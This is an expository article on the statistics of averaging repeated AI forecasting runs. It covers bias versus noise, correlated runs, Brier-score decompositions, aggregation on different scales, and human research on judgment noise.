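# Does averaging repeated AI forecasts remove noise but leave biases such as the disjunction fallacy?

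## Forecasts, their errors and the claim to be tested

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing news, past cases and general knowledge, usually where no existing statistical model covers the question. People have long made such forecasts, and in the last few years researchers and companies have also used large language models for them. These programs learn from vast amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. A language model often gives different probabilities when asked the same forecasting question twice, so many forecasting systems ask several times and average the answers.

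On a simple account, averaging repeated AI forecasts cancels the random part of their error and leaves the systematic part, which is the same in every answer. The disjunction fallacy, the mistake of giving "A or B" a lower probability than A alone or B alone, looks like a clear case of systematic error. This account is plausible, but it depends on assumptions about how language models make errors, and those assumptions need checking.

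### Questions, probabilities and the Brier score

A binary question has two possible outcomes, yes and no, and is worded precisely enough that people can agree afterwards on which one occurred. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, give a typical example from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasters. The question is whether an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country will be "widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025". A probability forecast is a number from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). A forecast of 0.3 means the forecaster expects a yes in about three out of ten such cases.

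The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces to a 1950 paper by Brier in meteorology. The score for one forecast is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 0.10 on the cyberattack question scores 0.01 (0.10 squared) if no such disaster happens and 0.81 (0.90 squared) if one does. The Brier score for a set of questions is the average of these scores, and lower is better. Someone who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

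Real scores fall within a narrow range. On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues list scores of 0.145 for the median answer of the general public and 0.111 for that of superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy. Gains in this field therefore tend to appear in the second or third decimal place.

Even the best possible forecast has an average Brier score above zero when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose that the right probability of a yes is 0.30. A forecaster who answers 0.30 will score 0.49 in three cases out of ten and 0.09 in the other seven, which averages 0.21. One who answers 0.20 will average 0.22, and one who answers 0.50 will average 0.25. No answer does better than 0.30, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting a different number. The remaining 0.21 is the outcome uncertainty, the part of the Brier score that comes from the world and not from the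 forecaster, so averaging forecasts cannot reduce it.

### How a language model arrives at a forecast

In the simplest set-up, a user pastes the question into a prompt and asks the model for a probability. Stronger systems let the model do research first. A lab at the investment firm Bridgewater built one such system, the AIA Forecaster. Its model writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to choose the next query. After several rounds, it reasons its way to one probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of catastrophic risks, uses a similar procedure, in which each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale.

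In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) asked a commercial system from FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system started three subagents (helper copies of the model with their own tasks), cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes. The forecast cost him $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%, depending on how one read the question.

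A run is one independent pass of this kind, from the question to a single probability; some authors call it a sample. The 7% came from one run, however many subagents took part, because the process produced only one forecast. In Alexander's comparison, the two systems' forecasts differ by 1.8 percentage points. With only one run from each, nobody can tell whether the systems consistently differ or whether either system's answer would vary by that much if he asked it again.

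AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges AI forecasters to be level with or ahead of top humans on traditional questions, but not yet on conditional ones ("if X happens, how likely is Y?").

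### Why a second run gives another answer

A language model writes text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next piece, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws something other than the most probable piece. So two runs can diverge at an early word, and a different word in a search query returns different articles.

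From there the differences grow. Alur and colleagues found single runs of their system unstable because a run may miss a key piece of information or rely too heavily on a wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past), and the model's randomness sometimes produces an outlier. They reasonably describe the divergence between runs as "both a bug and a feature", since runs that search differently make different mistakes but also find different evidence, and an average can draw on all of that evidence.

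At a temperature of zero the software always takes the top candidate, but small differences between repeated answers can remain. Computers round their sums, and the order in which a busy server adds numbers can change with the other requests it is handling, so two nearly tied candidates may swap places. There is little evidence on the size of this effect in forecasting. *Socio-Foundation* (2026), a paper on simulating the behaviour of individuals, describes a test that kept the trained model, the prompts and the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws) fixed and set the temperature to zero. The researchers still ran the whole test five times and reported a standard deviation across the runs. This is indirect support at best, because the tests were not forecasts and a second model also took part in them.

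Many commercial services do not let users fix the seed reliably. For these services, *What If TSF* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting time series, treats independent calls with the same settings as separate runs. When a forecaster searches the live web, tiny computational differences probably matter far less than differences in the search results.

All of these runs still use the same trained model, the same instructions and often the same collection of news. Every run therefore starts with whatever errors the model learned in training.

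### Bias and noise in five runs

Suppose the question is whether the European Central Bank will cut its main interest rate by 30 June, and suppose that the right probability is 0.30. Five runs of one model give these invented answers:

| Run | Answer | Distance from the mean answer (0.42) | Distance from the right probability (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.16 |
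| 3 | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.52 | +0.10 | +0.22 |
| 5 | 0.38 | −0.04 | +0.08 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0 | +0.12 |

Noise is the variation in the third column: the scatter of a forecaster's answers to one question around their own mean. Question-level bias is the +0.12 at the bottom right, the gap between the mean answer and the right probability. Every run shares it. Run 1 looks nearly perfect, but only because its noise happened to point the opposite way from the bias. (Strictly, five runs give only an estimate of the model's mean answer. A sixth would shift it a little.)

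A model can be biased on individual questions but have no overall bias, which is the average of the question-level biases over a set. Alur and colleagues describe how language models hedge towards 0.5, so that an event with a true probability of 0.85 may get a forecast of 0.6. If the same hedging lifts an event with a true probability of 0.15 to 0.4, the biases on the two questions are −0.25 and +0.25, and the overall bias is zero. Each forecast is still badly off in the same way on every run, so a model described as "unbiased on average" can still make errors of this size.

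Anyone can measure noise by asking the same question again. Bias is much harder to detect because nobody knows the right probability of a real event, only whether it happened. A researcher can look for bias by comparing forecasts with outcomes over many questions, or by checking for answers that could not all be right, whatever the outcomes.

### The disjunction rule

Probability theory supplies tests of that second sort. For any two events,

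P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

"Or" here includes the case where both happen. A and B together can never be more likely than B alone, so the last two terms add up to zero or more, and P(A or B) is at least P(A). By the same reasoning, it is at least P(B). Intuitively, "A or B" happens whenever A happens, so it cannot be less likely than A.

Suppose we also ask the model from the table whether the European Central Bank or the Bank of England will cut its main rate by 30 June. The news makes a Bank of England cut look unlikely, and the model answers 0.35. It gave the European Central Bank alone 0.42, so the two forecasts show the disjunction fallacy. We know before 30 June that at least one of them must be wrong, and that their absolute errors must add up to at least 0.07, the difference between them. But we can't tell from this difference which forecast is at fault.

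Such pairs occur in real forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard tracks the total risk of catastrophe alongside the risk of AI-related catastrophe. If both forecasts use the same threshold and deadline, the total risk must be at least as high as the AI-related risk, because the total is a disjunction that includes AI-related catastrophe.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules, but it can still be inaccurate. Forecasts of 0.90 for the European Central Bank and 0.95 for either bank would pass the test, even though the first would be badly wrong.

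*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) includes a verbal version of the rule among its simple valid inferences: if probably A, then probably A or B. This version is weaker, so a model can satisfy it and still break the numerical rule. For example, a model might give A a probability of 0.80 and "A or B" only 0.65, which makes both probable but ranks them in the wrong order.

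A model's error rates on other probability rules are little help in predicting its rate on disjunctions, because the rates can differ widely between rules. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models in English on the related rule for conjunctions, that A must be at least as likely as "A and B", and found violations in 0% to 10% of cases. The same models broke another rule, about how a probability should change as a dose increases, in 28% to 33% of cases.

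### The claim and its two premises

The claim is that averaging many runs removes the noise but leaves the question-level bias, and that the disjunction fallacy is part of that bias. The AIA Forecaster's design reflects the first part of this claim. It combines several runs to deal with their instability, then applies a separate formula to correct for hedging, which combining runs would not remove. Alur and colleagues also report that the plain mean is hard to beat and that many more elaborate ways of combining runs do worse.

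The claim needs two premises. One is that the variation between runs is random error that cancels when the runs are averaged. This requires the runs to deviate from their mean independently of each other, and a system can easily break that condition. Suppose it searches the news once and gives the same articles to five runs. If the search happened to return a misleading story, all five answers are skewed in the same direction, and averaging them does not remove the error. The error is still an accident of that search and not a fixed trait of the model, since a fresh search might have found something better. This is an example of dependence given the question, which is the extent to which two runs on one question deviate together from the mean answer to that question.

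The other premise is that all runs share the disjunction fallacy, which a single violation cannot establish. Suppose that over many runs the model's mean answers are 0.42 for the European Central Bank and 0.46 for either bank, which is coherent. With noise like that in the table, one run could still give 0.52 for the European Central Bank while another gave 0.41 for either bank. That pair would show a disjunction fallacy, but averaging would remove it. If the mean answers are instead 0.42 and 0.35, some pairs of runs will look coherent by chance, but averaging more runs will reveal the violation more reliably.

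Either premise can be false while the other is true. If the first is false, some of the noise survives, so averaging achieves less than claimed. If the second is false, averaging achieves more than claimed, because it also corrects an error that was supposed to be permanent. Even then, it would correct only the incoherence. In the example with coherent means, the model still gives the European Central Bank 0.42, when the right answer is 0.30.

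## What averaging does to each part of the error

The idea that noise cancels rests on a short piece of algebra. Take a run's answer to a question and subtract the right probability. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, write an error of this kind as a sum of three parts:

error of a run = μ + c + u

They worked on Fermi problems, which call for rough estimates of quantities nobody can look up, but the same split works for probabilities. Here μ is the overall bias, which is the same on every question. The term c is the question's own deviation from μ, which is positive on some questions, negative on others, and zero on average. The question-level bias is μ + c. The residual u is the noise, which changes from run to run and averages zero on each question.

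In the earlier table of five runs, run 4 produced a forecast of 0.52 when the right probability was 0.30, an error of +0.22. If the model's overall bias were +0.02, that error would split into μ = +0.02, c = +0.10 and u = +0.10.

The mean of N runs on one question contains μ and c in full, because every run shares them. Only the residuals can offset each other. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that the median and the trimmed mean (the mean without the most extreme answers) also keep whatever the runs share. If every answer rises by 0.05, the mean, median and trimmed mean all rise by 0.05.

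To get the expected squared error, square μ + c + (the average residual) and take the average over questions and runs. The cross-products drop out, because u averages zero on each question and c averages zero over the questions. Let A be the variance of c across questions and B the average variance of the residuals on a question. If the residuals are independent, their sum has variance N × B, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². That leaves B/N:

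expected squared error of the mean of N runs = μ² + A + B/N

Twice as many runs halve the last term and do nothing to the others, so μ² + A is a floor.

Which errors averaging can't remove depends on what changes between runs. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) describe the classical version of this formula, in which the random element is the training data, and note that it could instead be something else, such as a network's random starting weights. Repeated runs of a finished model don't repeat its training. An error caused by chance in training therefore counts as bias here, although the classical formula counts it as variance, and averaging more runs of the same model can't remove it.

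### Outcome uncertainty, and why one question cannot reveal bias

Real scores compare a forecast with an outcome, not with the right probability. If q is the right probability and f the forecast, then

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proves the general form of this by expanding the square. The term q(1 − q) is the outcome uncertainty. For the earlier forecast of 0.20 with q = 0.30, the two terms are 0.21 and 0.01. So the expected Brier score of an average of N runs is the outcome uncertainty plus μ² + A + B/N. (Wood and colleagues, like many statisticians, call the outcome uncertainty "noise". Here that word always means the variation between runs.)

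The formula assumes that a right probability exists. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes this as one of two common but philosophically different ways to link forecasts with events.

Suppose q is 0.30 and a model's answers average 0.20, a bias of −0.10. In seven cases out of ten, the event does not happen. The biased forecast then scores 0.04 and the correct forecast of 0.30 scores 0.09, so the biased one looks better. It scores worse only in the other three cases, with 0.64 against 0.49. More runs on the same question don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the 0.20.

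A researcher can detect the bias by using many questions. On 100 separate questions of this kind, about 30 events would happen, while the forecasts imply 20. Chance gives the count a standard deviation of about 4.6, so the gap would usually be noticeable. But this works only if the biases have the same sign. If half the questions have a bias of −0.10 and half +0.10, the average forecast matches the share of events that happen. To find the errors, the researcher would have to sort the questions by something related to the bias, such as the size of the forecast.

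### Ten runs, with independent and with shared noise

If the same model's noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, its variance is 0.0064. Adding the squared bias of 0.0100 gives a single run an expected excess squared error (the part above the outcome uncertainty) of 0.0164. Averaging ten independent runs reduces the variance to 0.00064 and the expected excess error to about 0.0106. With more runs, the expected excess error approaches the squared bias, 0.0100.

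Averaging ten runs therefore removes nine tenths of the noise term but only about a third of the excess error. When q is 0.30, the expected Brier score falls by only about 2.5%, from 0.2264 to 0.2206.

All this assumes independent residuals. Suppose instead that any two runs on the question have residuals with a correlation of r, which is the dependence given the question. The variance of the sum now includes the N separate variances and also N(N − 1) covariances, each r times as large as the variance. Dividing by N² gives

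variance of the mean = (variance of one run) × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

With r = 0.5, the mean of ten runs has a noise term of 0.0035 and an excess error of 0.0135. Adding more runs can lower the excess error only to 0.0132.

The same formula gives the effective number of runs, N/(1 + (N − 1)r), the number of uncorrelated runs that would reduce the error as much. As N grows, this number approaches 1/r. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) takes the formula from survey statistics, where Kish introduced it in 1965. A pollster learns less from interviewing five members of one household than from interviewing five strangers, because people who live together tend to be alike.

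| Runs averaged | Excess error, independent noise | Excess error, r = 0.5 | Effective number of runs, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0164 | 0.0164 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.0113 | 0.0138 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.0106 | 0.0135 | 1.82 |
| Limit | 0.0100 | 0.0132 | 2.00 |

So at r = 0.5, a thousand runs are worth less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar result for information sources in general and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

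A shared search, as in the earlier example, can easily produce a dependence of 0.5. If half of the noise variance comes from what the search happens to return and half from the reasoning afterwards, averaging ten runs leaves the search half (0.0032) unchanged and shrinks only the reasoning half.

Some systems do the research for each question in advance and put the results into a fixed prompt, as Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) did in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. Their repeated runs of a model could therefore differ only in how the model reasoned from the prompt. One could equally call the effect of an unlucky search a bias of that prompt, and the arithmetic would be the same.

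### Two meanings of "correlated runs"

Researchers also call runs correlated when they err on the same questions in the same direction. This error correlation across questions can be high even if the noise is fully independent.

Take a set of questions on which the model has a bias of −0.10 half the time and +0.10 the other half, again with independent noise of 0.08. Where one run is too low, a second run will usually be too low as well, because both share the question's bias. The correlation between their errors across the set is

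A / (A + B) = 0.0100 / 0.0164 = 0.61

Yet the noise cancels at the full rate, and averaging ten runs still brings the excess error down to 0.0106. The 0.61 comes entirely from the question-level biases. Fortuna and Bertalanič, in their work on scaling, similarly argue that for right and wrong answers, the correlation between independent samples from one model measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, not any interaction between the runs.

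The two correlations are easy to confuse because both fit the formula for the effective number of runs. With r = 0.61, ten runs count as 1.54 independent runs. This correlation already includes the bias, so dividing the whole excess error of one run by 1.54 gives the correct result, 0.0106. Someone who mistook 0.61 for the correlation given the question would divide only the noise by 1.54 and then add the squared bias. This gives 0.0142, which is too high because it counts the bias twice.

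The two can differ greatly. In the Fermi data, runs of one model were almost independent given the question, but their errors had a correlation of about 0.9 across questions.

A low error correlation across questions doesn't prove that the bias is small either. If the model were 0.10 too low on every question, all of that error would be overall bias. The correlation would be zero because a constant shift doesn't affect it, but averaging could not reduce the excess error below 0.0100.

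In forecasting, the errors of repeated runs can be correlated even without any bias. Fermi problems have known answers, but with real events a researcher usually has to measure the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every run. Suppose that the right probability is 0.30 for every question and that the model is unbiased, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.08. The shared outcome contributes a variance of 0.21 and the noise only 0.0064, so the errors of two runs have a correlation of 0.97. A correlation this high would be a poor reason to stop averaging, because averaging could still remove all of this model's excess error.

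A better test of whether runs are dependent, given the question, doesn't require knowing the outcome. Researchers can do several searches on a question and start several runs from each. If answers from the same search are closer together than answers from different searches, runs that start from the same search share some of their noise.

### The guaranteed gain over the average run

One benefit of averaging holds whether or not the forecasts are independent, and however large their bias is. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived this result, now called the ambiguity decomposition, for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*.

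Let m be the mean of the answers p₁ to p_N, and let y be the number that they should match. For each run i,

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Square both sides and average over the runs. The cross-product is 2(m − y) times the average of pᵢ − m, and that average is zero because deviations from a mean cancel exactly. Rearranging what is left gives

(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

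The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the runs minus the variance of their forecasts. Variance can't be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than that average, and it is smaller whenever any two runs differ.

The identity is true for any y, whether one takes the right probability or the outcome. The five runs from the earlier table (0.34, 0.46, 0.40, 0.52 and 0.38, with a mean of 0.42) give:

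| Value of y | Average squared error of the five runs | Spread | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (right probability) | 0.0184 | 0.0040 | 0.0144 |
| 1 (event happens) | 0.3404 | 0.0040 | 0.3364 |
| 0 (event does not happen) | 0.1804 | 0.0040 | 0.1764 |

The gain is 0.0040 in each row, so we know it before the event. This agrees with the 1/N formula, because the spread of N independent runs is on average B(1 − 1/N), and subtracting that from B leaves B/N.

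The comparison is only with the average run. Run 1, which answered 0.34, has a squared error of 0.0016 against the right probability, far below the mean's 0.0144, but nobody knows in advance which run will be more accurate than the mean.

The identity also does not imply that the mean will approach the truth. All five answers are above 0.30, so their average must be too. With more runs, the mean settles at the model's own mean answer, whether or not that is close to the truth.

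A larger gain from averaging can come with a worse forecast. If run 4 were 0.92 instead of 0.52, the spread would grow from 0.0040 to 0.0456, so averaging would gain more than ten times as much. But the mean would rise to 0.50, and its squared error would rise to 0.0400 because the outlier would add more to the average error than averaging would remove.

Krogh and Vedelsby also used the spread as a sign of error. The average squared error of the runs cannot be smaller than their spread, so wide disagreement means that at least some runs are far off. In one experiment, they trained five networks and repeatedly drew 800 random candidates for the next training example, choosing the one on which the networks disagreed most. The networks learned better from these examples than from random ones.

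Close agreement between runs proves much less. Krogh and Vedelsby observe that strongly biased networks tend to agree because they have learned similar functions. The spread also leaves out any noise the runs share. If ten runs share a search and r is 0.5, the spread reflects only the half of the noise that comes from reasoning, and the runs look more reliable than they are.

Alur and colleagues justify averaging in the AIA Forecaster using Jensen's inequality: a convex (bowl-shaped) function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. In their example, answering 0% or 100% at random gives an average score of 0.5, while always answering 50% gives 0.25 whatever happens. However, their formula averages the outcomes as well as the forecasts, which overstates how much averaging can reduce the error. In the example with a bias of −0.10, the left side of their inequality would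 be 0.01 and the right side 0.2264. Most of that difference is outcome uncertainty, and averaging the forecasts can lower the error only to 0.22. Their conclusion still holds, because the squared error is convex in the forecast even when the outcome is held fixed.

When researchers measure the gain, they should compare the mean with all the runs that went into it. A single run may be lucky or unlucky. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports both baselines for 965 questions. One of its models scored 0.1665 with a single sample and 0.1653 over all five samples, so the choice of baseline shifts the apparent gain by 0.0012. (The paper combined the five by their median, so the identity would not hold exactly there.)

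### How noise on one scale becomes bias on another

So far "the average" has meant the average of the probabilities, but many forecasters average log-odds instead. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and log-odds of 1, 3 and 5 correspond to probabilities of about 73%, 95% and 99.3%.

Suppose the right log-odds are 3, and half of a model's runs give 1 while the other half give 5. The errors on this scale, −2 and +2, are pure noise, and the runs average to the right answer of 95%. Converted to probabilities, the same runs give 73% and 99.3%, which average to 86%. Averaging the probabilities therefore turns the noise in the log-odds into a downward bias of nine percentage points, which more runs won't correct.

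Random error pushes average probabilities towards 50% because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. An error that raises the log-odds from 3 to 5 adds only four percentage points, while an equal error that lowers them to 1 takes away 22. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) gives this explanation. Extremizing is partly a correction for this effect.

Averaging log-odds can also introduce bias. If the right probability is 90% and the runs give 82% and 98% equally often, the probabilities average to 90%, but averaging the log-odds gives 94%. So a model has noise without bias only on a particular scale, which may not be the scale we average on.

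The median mostly avoids the problem because changing the scale doesn't change which answer is in the middle. Runs with log-odds of 1, 3 and 5 have a median of 95% on either scale, while their probabilities average 89%. With an even number of runs, the scale matters again, because the usual rule, as in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), is to average the two middle forecasts. With only two runs, that is the mean. But with bell-shaped noise and many runs, the median's variance is about 57% larger than the mean's.

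Only the plain mean has the guarantee of the previous section for the Brier score. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, imagine three weather models that put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The three ways of averaging give quite different answers:

| | Forecast | Squared error if it hits | Squared error if it misses |
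|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three models' scores | | 0.488 | 0.188 |
| Mean | 35% | 0.423 | 0.123 |
| Log-odds mean | 31% | 0.481 | 0.094 |
| Median | 25% | 0.563 | 0.063 |

The mean beats the average model by 0.065 whether the hurricane hits or misses. The median does best if it misses, but does worse than the average model if it hits. The log-odds mean beats the average model in both cases here, but it can do worse. For example, if two runs forecast 73% and 99.3% and the event does not happen, their average score is 0.761, while the mean scores 0.743 and the log-odds mean scores 0.907, which is worse than both.

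Neyman and Roughgarden prove that each proper scoring rule (one that rewards honest forecasts) has its own matching average. This is the plain mean for the Brier score and the log-odds mean for the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The matching average is guaranteed to beat the forecasters' average score, and by the same amount whatever happens.

Aitchison and colleagues overlook this condition. They use a plain mean with a version of the log score and say that the gain equals the disagreement between members under that score too. Wood and colleagues prove this only for the average that matches the score. A plain mean still beats the average run on the log score, but the size of the gain depends on the outcome.

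*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that advocates of averaging in log-odds also treat it as the standard method when the individual judgments are well calibrated (events given 70% happen about 70% of the time) and independent given the outcome. Repeated runs of one model fit these conditions poorly, since they share their training and often their sources. Even so, in a test in Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), averaging repeated runs in log-odds did slightly better than plain averaging. This may be only because the noise was more symmetric in log-odds.

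One of the log-odds mean's two practical drawbacks is its sensitivity to extreme answers. A single forecast of exactly 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, so under the rule in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* the combined forecast is 0 unless another forecast is exactly 1. Murphy's system prevents this by limiting submitted probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98, but the limit can turn noise into bias. If the right probability is 0.03 and the runs give 0.00 and 0.06 equally often, the limit raises the lower answer to 0.02 and the arithmetic mean from 0.03 to 0.04.

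The other drawback is that log-odds averaging can break the rules of probability. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers three events of which exactly one must happen. If each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each, every expert's probabilities add up to 100%, and so do the plain means. The log-odds means are about 32.5% each and add up to only 97%. The disjunction rule only requires that "A or B" is at least as likely as A. If every run answers both questions and respects that order, the mean, the median and the log-odds mean all respect it too.

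The choice between the mean, the log-odds mean and the median matters little for forecasts near the middle of the probability scale. For the five runs between 0.34 and 0.52, the mean is 0.420, the log-odds mean 0.419 and the median 0.40. Alur and colleagues found that the mean and the median of ten runs differed by only 0.0002 in Brier score. The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds matters most for questions with answers near 0 or 1, such as the risk of a rare disaster, where noise can move a forecast much further in one direction than the other.

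## What research on human judgment found about noise and averaging

Psychologists studied noise in people long before anyone averaged the answers of language models. The best-known account is *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about unwanted variation in professional judgments such as prison sentences and insurance premiums. Its central formula is the error equation:

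mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Kahneman and his co-authors are mostly interested in organisations, where many people judge similar cases. Their formula resembles the earlier one for a single run, but their noise includes differences between people as well as one person's inconsistency. They divide this noise into three components, whose squares add up to noise².

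Level noise comes from differences in people's average judgments, as when one judge is harsher than another across all cases. Pattern noise comes from people's lasting reactions to particular kinds of case. A judge who is lenient overall may always be hard on fraud, for example. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgments of the same case, which may depend on mood, fatigue or the case that came before. (The book sometimes counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, and then calls the lasting part "stable pattern noise".)

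Repeated runs of one model have only the last of these:

| Component | Among human forecasters | Among runs of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | Some people give higher probabilities than others on average | None: the model's level is its overall bias |
| Pattern noise | People differ in their lasting views on particular questions | None: the model's one pattern is part of its question-level bias |
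| Occasion noise | The same person answers differently on another day | The variation between runs |

An error that counts as noise in a crowd can count as bias in a single model. Suppose that a group of forecasters has a squared shared bias of 0.0025, and that level, pattern and occasion noise have variances of 0.0025, 0.0100 and 0.0025. One person's forecast then has an expected excess error of 0.0175. Averaging many people's forecasts reduces this to almost 0.0025. Averaging many forecasts from one typical person reduces it only to 0.0150, because that person's level and pattern affect every forecast. These numbers are invented, but Kahneman and his co-authors also think that lasting pattern noise is usually the largest of the three noise components.

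### One person's second guess

In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) tested how much people gain from averaging their own answers. They asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Then, without warning, they asked everyone to guess again, some immediately and others three weeks later.

Averaging a person's two guesses reduced mean squared error by 6.5% relative to the first guess when the second came immediately, and by 16% when it came three weeks later. Vul and Pashler estimated that guessing again immediately helps about a tenth as much as getting another person's guess, and guessing again after three weeks helps about a third as much.

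If the two guesses are equally accurate, the earlier formula for correlated errors gives a reduction of (1 − r)/2. Gains of 6.5% and 16% therefore imply error correlations across questions of about 0.87 and 0.68. The delay probably helped because people had forgotten their first answer and some of the reasoning behind it. A fresh run of a language model has no memory of earlier runs, so no delay is needed. But it still relies on the same training, much as a person has mostly the same knowledge three weeks later.

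Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get a more independent second guess without the wait. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. About half of the students then dated the events again. The others saw their first answers and had to assume these were wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether each date was too early or too late, and give a new one. Herzog and Hertwig call this method dialectical bootstrapping. They also calculated how much each student in this group would have gained from averaging their first answer with another student's.

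| Second estimate | Gain in accuracy from averaging (percentage points) | Pairs with the true date between them |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, asked again | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| The same person, after reconsidering | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1 | 17.6% |

The last column matters because Herzog and Hertwig measured absolute error, in years. If an event happened in 1800 and the guesses are 1810 and 1820, their average is wrong by 15 years, which is no better than picking one at random. If they are 1810 and 1780, the average is wrong by only 5 years. With squared error, averaging beats a random pick whenever the guesses differ, so these gains aren't directly comparable with Vul and Pashler's.

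Averaging in a second guess can also make an estimate less accurate. If the true value is 1800 and the first guess is 1820, averaging helps only when the second guess lies between 1740 and 1820. A second guess below the true value can therefore be almost three times as far off as the first and still help. But about a quarter of the students who reconsidered their answers ended up less accurate after averaging than with their first guesses alone.

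It is doubtful that the instruction to reconsider made the difference. Herzog and Hertwig used each student's median gain over the 40 events, which is zero for someone who repeats the same date for most events, even if their other second guesses are very useful. The difference between the two groups disappears with measures of accuracy that don't depend on how often people repeat themselves. The advantage of asking another person is better supported, since Vul and Pashler also found it with squared error.

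### Shared and separate evidence

Questions about dates and percentages have fixed answers, but two people can give different probabilities for the same event without either having made a mistake, because they may know different things.

Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges*, tested predictions about two situations. In the first, the judges' estimates are independent once we know whether the event is true, roughly as if each judge had separate evidence. The average should then be highly diagnostic, meaning it separates true events from false ones very well. In the second, the judges' estimates differ only by independent random errors. The average may then be well calibrated, but it can't separate true events from false ones any better than the judges' shared evidence allows. If that evidence supports a probability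 of 70%, averaging away the errors gives 70%, and three in ten such events still won't happen.

Two experiments showed that these predictions held under less than ideal conditions, and that as few as two to six judges were enough for a substantial improvement. Ariely and colleagues also compared averaging between judges with averaging one judge's repeated estimates. Herzog and Hertwig cite this work to support the assumption that two people's errors are less correlated than the errors in one person's repeated estimates.

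Runs of one model with a fixed prompt closely resemble judges who have the same evidence. If each run does its own search, the runs have partly different evidence, so some of the variation between them is not error.

### Telling bias, information and noise apart

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model, called BIN, to distinguish these three sources of variation in forecasts. They explain it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads.

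Suppose forecasters estimate the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should answer 0.25. One who sees the first toss should answer 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. These answers vary with the outcome, so the variation is information. A forecaster who sees neither toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 0.36, and this error is bias. A forecaster who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one will also answer 0.5 or 0, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

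For real events, the model imagines a total S of all the evidence for and against, including evidence that doesn't exist yet. The event happens if S is above zero. Each forecaster has a reading R of this total and turns it into a probability, unaware of any bias or noise in it. Both S and R follow a bell curve, and S has a variance of 1. Then

bias = mean of R − mean of S

information = covariance of R and S

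noise = variance of R − covariance of R and S

Nobody can observe S or R directly. The researchers estimate the three quantities by comparing many forecasts with what happened.

The BIN model's definitions differ slightly from the ones used so far. The model has a single bias for a whole group of forecasters and all questions, so it captures only overall bias. If a forecaster is always too high on some questions and too low on others, in a way unrelated to the outcomes, the model counts this as noise, although asking the same forecaster again would never remove it. It also counts overconfidence and underconfidence as noise.

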